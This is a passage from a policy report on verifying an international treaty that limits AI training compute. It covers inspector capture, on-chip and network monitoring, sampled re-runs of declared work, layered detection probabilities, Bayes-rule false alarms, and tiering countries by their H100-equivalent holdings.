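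Inspectors can also become too close to their hosts to report them, a problem known as capture. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships and even marriages that came out of the inspections, though these don't show that anyone ignored a violation. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by rotating its staff, making them work in pairs and having colleagues elsewhere review the camera footage. The Americans at Votkinsk worked in pairs, and from late 1989 they usually changed team leaders every month or two.

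Rotation wouldn't remove the financial temptation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A resident inspector might hesitate to accuse a company that could later offer them a job at several times their salary. A treaty could pay inspectors more and bar them from working for companies they had recently inspected, but the ban might make recruitment harder. Short terms of service also make it harder to retain expertise, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW already loses because it limits its inspectors to seven years.

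Companies would also worry about commercial secrets, since resident inspectors could learn how a data centre arranges its servers, when it plans to expand and perhaps who its customers are. Scher and colleagues would limit verification to the information inspectors need. Baker argues that methods for checking chips without exposing the data on them could address most of these concerns, but researchers still have to develop those methods. Chip owners might still be uneasy about having inspectors nearby, though states accepted that risk in nuclear arms control.

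Inspectors can sometimes work with limited information. At Votkinsk they needed a missile's length and diameter, but not its full design. In a data hall, cameras could cover the doors, racks and network cables while leaving the operators' screens out of view.

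## Monitoring through hardware

An instrument connected to the chips in Arden's data hall might record what they are computing, which an inspector standing there can't see. Baker and colleagues describe putting one inside the chips, on the network between them, or outside the computing equipment, for example on the power supply. An instrument inside the chip can record the most but is the hardest for rival states to trust.

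### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved signature. Baker and colleagues suggest that this software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job. The certificate would identify the code and data that produced a model, or the model that produced an answer. If the software also prevented the operator from skipping or deleting certificates, inspectors would have a full history of the chip's work.

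Inspectors could rely on that history only if they trusted the companies that designed and made the chip, and knew that the operator hadn't tampered with it. American inspectors in China might have to trust Huawei, and Chinese inspectors in the United States might have to trust Nvidia. Even a thorough examination could miss sabotage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The change added no circuitry and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

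Hardware security features have a mixed track record at best. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. For 2024, Intel counted 55 newly discovered flaws in its own and AMD's security features.

Monitoring features built into chips would, if they worked, be more accurate than taps or sensors, because the chip has direct access to the code and data. A flaw in these features might let a state falsify the records of every chip of the same model. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

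A simpler function is to confirm roughly where a chip is. Servers at known locations would send it a coded message that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could show that a chip hadn't gone to another continent, but it probably wouldn't detect a move to a hidden building across town.

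### Taps on the network

Chips working on the same job constantly exchange data, and a network tap copies some of that traffic. Inspectors would keep a random sample and compare it with the traffic the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues think this could reveal falsely described jobs and large undeclared ones.

Because a tap is separate from the AI chip, engineers can add it to existing equipment and design it for security instead of speed. Arden would need to be sure the device wasn't being used to steal its models, and the inspectorate would need to be sure Arden hadn't altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all states use the same simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a random sample of them.

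How much traffic a tap misses depends on its position. Capturing all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign advanced networking hardware, some of which they package with the chips. A tap farther from the chips is easier to install but captures less, and it is of little use if the operator encrypts the traffic and withholds the key.

### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors can measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals without reading any of the operator's data. Inspectors would use the measurements to check whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Suppose Arden declares a job that should occupy its whole cluster for 20 days, but the job takes 25. The five extra days are enough for two runs of 10^25 FLOP. Arden could blame inefficient code, so the inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast the job could have run. Baker and colleagues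 list that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

Both sides can examine a power meter more easily than a processor, though either might still suspect the other of tampering with it. The bigger problem is that inspectors have to infer the number of operations indirectly, from power use. A sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but covering all the world's data centres would take millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

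Software can also try to classify a job from its power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the users in the data had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who do. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

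Baker and colleagues conclude that taps and sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Even a small share may be too much at a site as large as Arden's, where 1% of a year's computing is enough for a run above 10^25 FLOP.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Taps and sensors are most useful when inspectors have a detailed account of what the chips were supposed to be doing. To test that account, inspectors can repeat some of the work:

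1. Arden records each job, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. It sends the inspectorate a hash of each entry. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. If Arden later changes the entry, the hash will no longer match.
2. The inspectorate picks entries at random.
3. Arden sends the original records for those entries to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes.
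4. The cluster runs that part of the job again and compares the result with the one Arden recorded.
5. The inspectorate learns whether the results match, but doesn't see the model or the data.

Suppose 1% of the work in Arden's record is forbidden training under a false description. The sampling formula for missing chips also applies, so 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The table uses figures from Cankaya's working paper.

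| Entries checked | Chance of finding a 1% breach | Chance of finding a 0.1% breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

These figures assume that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If one false entry in ten passed the test, 300 checks would have a 93% chance of finding the 1% breach.

The share also depends on the period the audit covers. A run of 10^25 operations would take up about 0.7% of a year's work at Arden's site, so an annual audit would need about 450 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. In a weekly audit, the same run would fill about a third of the record, and seven checks would be enough. If Arden spread the run over the whole year, seven checks a week would still have about a 91% chance of finding it by the end of the year, though possibly too late to stop it.

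This arithmetic holds only if the record is complete. If Arden left the forbidden run out, inspectors could not find it by re-running entries, however many they checked. They would need taps or sensors to detect that the chips had done unrecorded work.

A state might also forge a record that passes the test, such as a series of saved models that didn't come from the reported training. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop reliable ways to detect such forgeries.

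The inspectorate would supply and guard the trusted cluster's computers, while Arden would control everything that left the room, search the staff on their way out, and block radio signals. But if the cluster used the same chips as Arden, a hidden flaw in them could make the cluster return whatever result Arden had recorded. The inspectorate could avoid this by simulating Arden's chips on its own hardware, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much. If each check took one H100-hour, 300 simulated checks would cost the same as 3 million H100-hours, or about 0.3% of Arden's yearly capacity. It would be cheaper for Arden to convert its code to run on the inspectorate's chips.

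### Two designs for existing data centres

Two designs from 2026 are meant to make this kind of check work with chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway would overwrite the parts of each packet's header where Arden could hide a message, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing couldn't carry one either. It would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the inspectorate.

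A passive splitter on the optical fibre would give Arden a copy of everything the inspectorate received. Arden could calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else had left, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

For a site with 100,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) and a year of outgoing traffic 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They deliberately assumed very wasteful storage, so the real figure could be much lower.

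Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but the 100,000-chip site would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Dedicated hardware should be far faster, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers on 100-gigabit links. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

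The gateway is meant to stop a state from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it wouldn't directly detect the work. The largest remaining leak is through a model's answers, which vary slightly for technical reasons and so could carry hidden data. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If inspectors could reproduce every answer exactly, no unexplained variation would be left to hide data in. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive, and Arden could always use the model inside the building.

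Cankaya's working paper for MIRI builds a wider system around such taps. It replaces the trusted cluster with three small clusters in a sealed room at Arden's site, one trusted by Arden, one by the inspectorate, and one by a third party. Each would re-run the sampled work, and no result would leave the room unless the three clusters' results agreed.

For the clusters to get identical results, Arden would have to log details such as chip type, software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed at once. Cankaya has reproduced the calculations of one small language model exactly in software, but hasn't yet made the program efficient.

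The system could also test whether a machine's memory holds a hidden model. Inspectors would fill the memory with random data, then ask for random pieces of it and time the replies. If something else occupied part of the memory, the machine would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

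Cankaya's targets are for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it. The system is also easier to apply to inference than to training, which is a serious drawback for a treaty that mainly restricts training. Taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips used for inference, but for training, inspectors would need a perimeter around a much larger cluster, or taps on internal links that carry far more data.

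### Protecting the operator's secrets

Hashes don't automatically protect confidential data. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically chooses from about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered one token and nothing unpredictable, the inspectorate could hash every possible token and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

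The inspectorate could also misuse the sealed room. If its cluster deliberately disagreed with the others, the absence of a result would send one bit of information. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum rate of such faults.

Arden could remove the need for the room with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Researchers have used one older Nvidia A100 chip to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in about 13 minutes. At that rate, Cankaya estimates, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that false reports made up less than 0.028% of the day's work. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, though this estimate is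 an extrapolation well beyond the tested model. Researchers also still have to make the proofs reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips.

Another approach uses Confidential Computing, a security feature on some chips that lets two parties combine secret data in a program they have both approved, without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Ansari notes that current versions for AI chips can't cover a job spread over several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

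### Telling a fault from a breach

Large data centres have hardware failures every day. During one of Meta's training runs, 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, Arden's 50,000 chips would have 24 failures a day. A state could invent failures to hide a forbidden job or send a short message, so inspectors can't ignore them.

Re-running can also produce mismatches when nobody has cheated, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory. If such faults caused one in 1,000 checks of accurate entries to fail, an audit of 300 accurate entries would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a breach would soon accuse a complying state, but accepting a fault as the explanation for every mismatch would let a state cheat with little risk.

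Cankaya's design can distinguish some causes of a failed check. If Arden can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails outright. If the data matches the hash but the re-run gives a different result, Arden may have lied or the equipment may have failed, so inspectors have to investigate. If the three clusters disagree with one another, inspectors would first suspect the auditing equipment. Engineers would need to test the system for typical errors before a treaty relied on it, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate.

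### When a monitor becomes an off-switch

Some proposals would also let the monitoring hardware stop a chip from working. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip would need a licence that expires regularly, and it would slow to 1% of its normal speed if nobody renewed the licence. In another, thousands of small circuits across the chip would each check for a licence and disable part of the chip if they didn't find one.

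An off-switch would help against hidden sites, because smuggled chips would stop being useful when their licences expired. It would also give whoever issues the licences power over another country's economy and perhaps its armed forces. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically speculative, and also says it still needs technical research.

One way to limit this power is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Another, which Baker and colleagues suggest, is to have the state's own chips issue the licences while inspectors watch. The inspectors would learn how many chips were in use but couldn't turn them off. The state would still need backups in case somebody sabotaged the licensing chips.

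Network equipment can create a similar risk without any licences. All of a site's traffic would have to pass through the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, so a fault or sabotage there could cut the data centre off from its customers. A passive splitter only copies the light in a fibre and has no electronics that could block it.

### What a treaty could use now

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new basic research. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. The table lists the ratings most relevant to hardware monitoring.

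| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Classifying jobs from their power and network use | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Near-term |
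| Confirming a chip's software with existing security features | Near-term; requires R&D to resist states |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proving how a model was trained | Requires R&D |
| A separate processor in a tamper-proof case that monitors the AI chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences that several states must sign before a training run | Speculative |

The mechanisms most needed to verify treaties are therefore the least mature. Counting operations and proving how a model was trained would directly test compliance with a limit on training, but neither is ready. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The list has no separate entry for gateways that hash traffic.

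Features inside chips would take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in early 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip production may have spread to more companies and countries by then, which would make it harder to require the features everywhere.

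A treaty signed now could use billing records and power meters at declared sites. Inspectors could also use software that classifies jobs to choose which ones to investigate, but they shouldn't base an accusation on it until researchers have tested it against deliberate deception. Location checks could follow fairly soon. On-chip certificates, accounting of all computing, and re-runs that can withstand a state's attempts to cheat are still being researched.

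Traffic hashing is also not ready, but states could start using it before the methods for re-running work are finished. Once engineers had built a gateway and tried to defeat it, a treaty could require states to submit hashes of their traffic and keep the original data. Inspectors could later examine that data with better software, so a state that cheated in the first year would also have to avoid detection by tools developed afterward.

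## Adding up the detection confidence

To judge a ladder as a whole, an inspectorate has to estimate how likely its rungs are to catch each kind of breach, then look at the lowest estimate, because Baker and colleagues expect a rational cheat to take the path least likely to be detected. Iraq's secret nuclear programme was not the only one to take such a path. Baker's review found that the IAEA's earlier safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although the weapons programmes involved all ended or were exposed before they produced a bomb.

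### A worked example

A state that cheats escapes detection only if every measure misses the breach. If the measures fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it:

chance of detection = 1 − (chance that measure 1 misses × chance that measure 2 misses × …)

In a simple example from Harack and colleagues, a state that could evade one mechanism 20% of the time and another 5% of the time would evade both only 1% of the time.

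The table applies the formula to two ways of cheating: building a hidden site and misusing a declared one. The probabilities in the second column are illustrative assumptions. No field trial has measured them for a whole AI verification regime.

| Rung added | What it catches on its own | Hidden site, total | Misuse of declared site, total | Weakest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual declarations | 30% of hidden sites, 5% of misuse | 30% | 5% | 5% |
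| Remote sensing | 60% of hidden sites | 72% | 5% | 5% |
| Periodic visits | 40% of misuse | 72% | 43% | 43% |
| Resident inspectors | 60% of misuse | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Hardware-enabled monitoring | 90% of misuse | 72% | 98% | 72% |

For a hidden site, declarations miss 70% of cases and remote sensing misses 40%. Both miss 28%, so together they catch 72%.

Without remote sensing, the chance of finding a hidden site would stay at 30%. The chance of detection on the weakest path could then never exceed 30%, however many inspectors and sensors the treaty put in declared sites. Adding remote sensing may seem to achieve nothing at first, because the state can still misuse a declared site with little risk.

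Hardware monitoring, the last and most intrusive rung, does not improve detection on the weakest path in this example. It raises the chance of catching misuse from 77% to 98%, but a state could respond by building a hidden site, and the chance of finding that site would still be 72%. If the treaty used hardware monitoring instead of resident inspectors, the chance of catching misuse would be 94%, and the chance of finding a hidden site would not change.

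### When the last rung matters

Different assumptions can reverse this result. Each row below changes one part of the example.

| Changed assumption | Weakest path without hardware monitoring | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72% |
| Remote sensing finds 80% of hidden sites | 77% | 86% |
| Remote sensing finds 5% of hidden sites | 34% | 34% |
| Visits catch 0.5% of misuse, and resident inspectors 20% | 24% | 72% |
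| A whistleblower programme also catches 50% of both kinds of breach | 86% | 86% |

Hardware monitoring starts to help once remote sensing finds more than about 67% of hidden sites, because misuse of a declared site is then less likely to be detected than a hidden site. If the hidden site is small enough to fit in an ordinary building, remote sensing might find only 5%. Even resident inspectors then add nothing, because visits already make misuse riskier than hiding.

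The fourth row uses the earlier estimates for a forbidden run of two and a half days at Arden's site. For a run that short, hardware monitoring is the most valuable rung, raising detection confidence on the weakest path from 24% to 72%. The original values of 40% for visits and 60% for resident inspectors better suit breaches that last for months or involve moving equipment. A large state can finish a forbidden run in days, so the fourth row is probably more accurate for the top tier. It still assumes that the hardware catches 90% of misuse, which no existing system has been shown to do against a state.

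Whistleblowers help because they can reveal either kind of breach. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification. They treat satellite images, site cameras and inspections of suspect buildings only as supplements, because each is too limited or too easy to get round. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 100 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%, compared with 10% if only ten people knew.

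Harack and colleagues are more sceptical of whistleblowing, because a government could choose loyal staff, threaten their families, or hide the work from everyone who might meet the inspectors. They assume that whistleblowers can help verify academic research in open societies, but not military or secret government projects. The 50% in the table may therefore be too high for the cases that matter most, and automation could lower the true figure further by letting fewer people run a project.

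A treaty could also make hidden sites harder to supply. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones or making them harder to supply. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search only for chips that a state had hidden before the treaty began.

### What the weakest-path rule leaves out

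The rule assumes that a state knows which path is weakest. If it couldn't tell and chose at random, hardware monitoring would raise the average chance of catching it from 75% to 85% in the original example. This is an argument for some secrecy. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details of the methods to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that a state has to worry about unknown checks.

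Hardware monitoring could also serve as a backup if inspections stopped. Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors while the treaty was still in force. If Arden did the same but left the monitoring hardware running, the chance of catching misuse would be about 90%. Without the hardware, the chance would fall to the 5% that declarations provide.

A state can also combine two smaller violations. Suppose a hidden site half the size had a 30% chance of detection, and a run half the size at a declared site had a 20% chance. A state that did both would face a 44% chance of detection, well below the 72% for a single large violation.

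Finally, designers can overlook or underestimate a path, as MIRI did with distributed training. If inspectors had only a 20% chance of catching that kind of training, it would be the regime's weakest path, regardless of the table's figures for hidden and declared sites.

### Measures that fail together

Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison works only if the holes are in different places. Grid records could reveal a large data centre that satellites miss, but not if the state has built it underground with its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart think a state might be able to power a site with 100,000 H100s in secret, because they estimate that the chips draw about 130 MW and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

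If every hidden site that escaped remote sensing also escaped the check on declarations, the two together would catch 60%, not 72%. In Harack and colleagues' example, the state's chance of evading both mechanisms would be 5%, five times the estimate that assumes independence. Repeating a measure also adds less than independence would imply, because satellites that miss an underground site this year will probably miss it next year too.

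Whether overlapping failures make hardware monitoring more useful depends on which measures fail together. If all the measures on each path failed together, each path would be only as strong as its best measure, and the weakest path would have a 60% chance of detection with or without the hardware. If only the visits and the resident inspectors failed together, because the same forged records fooled both, the chance of catching misuse without hardware monitoring would fall from 77% to 62%, making misuse the weakest path. Adding the hardware would then raise the chance of detection on the weakest path to 72%.

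Some failures could defeat every rung at once. Suppose a spy in the inspectorate helped the state avoid every check in one out of five cheating attempts. All five rungs together would then catch 78% of misuse instead of 98%, and adding rungs that the spy could also defeat would not raise the figure above 80%.

Measures can also reinforce each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could hide from satellites by building underwater, but might then have to hire one of the few companies that know how, which would create more potential whistleblowers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centres are. If declarations caught only hidden sites that remote sensing missed, the two together would find 90% of hidden sites. The same two assumed values can therefore give any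 total from 60% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

### Why most alarms may be false

An accurate measure can still produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose an inspectorate checks 1,000 sites in a year, 5 of which are in breach. Its measure detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites.

real alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 995 × 0.01 = 9.95

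share of alarms that are real = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.95) = 31%

This applies Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The result depends on both how common breaches are and how accurate the measure is.

| Breaches per 1,000 sites | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 1% | 31% |
| 50 | 1% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 82% |

Adding rungs makes false alarms more common. In the worked example, four rungs together caught 98% of misuse. If each rung had a 1% false-alarm rate and the inspectorate acted on any alarm, it would get about 39 false alarms for every 5 real ones. A cheating state could then plausibly claim that its alarm was false.

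The inspectorate could instead treat an alarm as a reason for a second check. If the second check were independent and equally accurate, about 98% of the alarms it confirmed would be real. But the two checks would catch only 81% of breaches, because a breach would have to trigger both. Both alarms might also have the same innocent cause, such as a wave of chip repairs that breaks seals and changes a site's power use.

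### How much confidence is enough?

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and they treat the level of certainty required as a political choice. They imagine a flawless verification system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware, and say that how much its rivals should worry about the other 20% depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

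How much the uncovered 20% matters also depends on how many chips the state has. The same gap could be harmless in the lowest tier but defeat the treaty in the highest. For the small state with 500 H100s, the gap would be 100 chips, which would need eight years to perform 10^25 operations. For the large state with two million, it would be 400,000 chips, which could do the same in about 18 hours.

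In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections, and their positions reflected political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI could make a similar compromise by restricting only activities for which they can detect breaches with enough confidence.

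The 90% that Baker and colleagues suggest might be sufficient is confidence that a state is complying, which depends on both the chance of detecting a breach and how suspicious the other side was to begin with. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating. If a ladder with a 72% chance of detection on its weakest path finds nothing, the rival can be 89% confident that the state is complying. If the rival starts at 50%, the same result leaves it only 78% confident, and it would need an 89% chance of detection on the weakest path to reach 90% confidence. Rivals that trust each other less therefore need more verification to reach the same confidence.

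Deterrence may require less. A state that weighs only its expected gains and losses will comply if:

chance of detection > gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if detected)

The gain is what the state wins if nobody detects the breach. If the gain and the loss are equal, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. If the loss is three times the gain, anything above 25% is enough. On this reasoning, the 72% in the worked example would deter a state unless it valued the gain at more than about 2.6 times the loss.

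A powerful AI model may be worth more than that to a government, particularly if it can keep the model after inspectors discover the breach. Other states may also fail to punish the breach. If they punished only half of detected breaches, a 72% chance of detection would deter no better than a 36% chance of punishment.

Baker adds that weak verification can tempt a state to cheat because it fears that its rival will cheat first, even if it would prefer that both sides complied. The case for accepting moderate confidence is therefore strongest for small states, which can't gain much by cheating and wouldn't frighten others into doing the same. For the largest holders of compute, a treaty would need either near-certainty or a way to stop forbidden runs before they start.

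### Getting real numbers

Nuclear history can't supply the missing probabilities, because Baker found so few known attempts to cheat the strongest verification systems. Even if a system had caught all three of three attempts, its true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The record also leaves out violations that nobody discovered.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, followed by tests in which leading experts try to defeat the methods. To be 95% confident that a measure catches at least 90% of breaches, testers would need it to catch 29 out of 29 independent attempts. This might be affordable for mislabelled computing jobs or swapped chips, but nobody is likely to build 29 secret data centres for a test. An inspectorate could instead ask companies to leave some existing sites off a list, then count how many its analysts find. Such a test would probably overstate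 the chance of finding a site that a government had worked to hide. Testers would also need to try several rungs against the same attempt, because testing each rung separately can't show how often they fail together.

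## Deciding how many tiers to have

A state's tier determines which rungs it accepts, and the detection probabilities in the previous section depend on those rungs. A treaty with five rungs could have between one and five tiers. More tiers let the treaty match the checks more closely to the danger, but they also add boundaries that states can argue about. The examples below assume that the treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

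### From one line to five tiers

| Scheme | Lines, in H100-equivalents | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 16 per facility | Continuous verification of every facility above the line |
| Two tiers | 1 million | Lower tier: declarations and remote sensing. Upper tier: all five rungs |
| Three tiers | 5,000 and 100,000 | Bottom tier: declarations and remote sensing. Middle tier: visits as well. Top tier: all five rungs |
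| Five tiers | 1,000, 5,000, 100,000 and 1 million | One more rung at each step |

The one-line scheme comes from Scher and colleagues, and the other lines are illustrative. The main advantage of having one line is that no country is left lightly watched, so a developer has nowhere to move a forbidden run. States also can't reduce their duties by staying just under a higher line. But a laboratory with 20 chips would have the same basic duty as a data centre with a million.

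Two tiers would separate the United States and China from everyone else. These two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable AI models, according to a chart by Poleg that uses Epoch AI's database. A line at 1 million H100-equivalents would probably fall in a wide gap between China and the next country, and few governments could then claim to be in the wrong tier.

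A three-tier system adds a group that accepts visits but not resident inspectors. The earlier warning-time calculation suggests where the lines could go. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, an annual check is enough for up to 7,400 H100-equivalents, and above 97,000 even continuous monitoring gives too little warning. The table rounds these figures to 5,000 and 100,000. The calculation was for one site, so applying the figures to a national total assumes the worst case, in which the state links all its chips.

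With five tiers, no state has to accept a measure until its compute justifies it. A state whose compute is growing also takes on new duties one at a time, whereas in the two-tier scheme it would go straight from filing a form to hosting foreign inspectors.

A treaty could instead grade sites and ignore national totals. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents by 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That is probably more than any country has except the United States and China. Grading by site would mean the same checks for identical data centres in Texas and Norway, so neither government could complain that its country had been singled out. Inspectors also wouldn't need national totals, which nobody has published for most states.

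A state could get around site grading by splitting its chips among small sites, and hidden chips don't belong to any listed site. To decide how hard to search a country for hidden chips, the inspectorate needs an estimate of how many the country could have.

### Where the compute is

The newest country figures come from Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They searched public records for data centres that appear to be built for AI and found 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024, of which the United States had 9.2 GW, or 67%. The table shows their 2030 projections, based on published construction plans. The last two rows follow from their finding that the ten largest countries would have 93% of the total.

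| Country or group | AI-oriented capacity in 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.3 GW | 73% |
| China | 2.5 GW | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 GW | 3% |
| Next seven countries together | About 5.9 GW | 12% |
| All other countries | About 3.4 GW | 7% |

The figure for China is probably too low, because the method depends on what companies and governments disclose. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's site data, included 86 sites in September 2026, only three of them Chinese. Globaia attributes the small number of Chinese sites to the limits of open sources. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the world's compute at the time.

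Other countries have much less. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5%. It adds that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

Most countries may have almost no AI compute. Xie and colleagues report results for 80 regions, some of which are individual US states, so well over a hundred of the 193 UN members have no identified AI data centre. Some of these countries may still have a few thousand chips in ordinary buildings.

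### Placing real countries

The next table places some real countries in tiers using public estimates. The figures for Norway and Australia come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, and each covers only one site, so the national totals may be higher. The range for Malaysia assumes 500 to 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt at its 473 MW site in Johor Bahru.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Two tiers | Three tiers | Five tiers |
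|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 14 million | Upper | Top | 5 |
| China | About 2 million | Upper | Top | 5 |
| Malaysia | 240,000–660,000 | Lower | Top | 4 |
| United Kingdom | Perhaps 100,000 | Lower | Middle or top | 3 or 4 |
| Norway | At least 50,773 | Lower | Middle | 3 |
| Australia | At least 46,488 | Lower | Middle | 3 |
| South Korea | Sources conflict | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
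| Most other states | No identified AI data centre | Lower | Bottom | 1 or 2 |

The British figure is very rough. Xie and colleagues' growth rates imply that the United Kingdom used about 0.5% of the world's AI electricity in 2024. The same share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be about 100,000, which is on the boundary.

South Korea is even harder to place. Xie and colleagues group it with the United States and China as the core of AI electricity use in 2024, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating there in June 2026. The two groups were counting different things, since Xie and colleagues look for buildings with the power and cooling that AI needs, and those buildings may not contain many AI chips.

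In the five-tier scheme, the highest tier would have only two members, and the one below it would have Malaysia and perhaps a few others. Most states would be in Tiers 1 and 2, but outsiders couldn't tell which of the two a state belonged in. The boundary between them is 1,000 H100s, too few for satellites to identify reliably, so states would in effect choose their own tier by what they declared.

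The two-tier scheme has the opposite problem, in that its lower tier is too broad. Norway's known site could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days, and a Malaysian site with 400,000 H100-equivalents could do so in about a week. Both sites would get the same light checks as a state with 500 chips. In the earlier worked example, declarations and remote sensing caught only 5% of misuse at declared sites.

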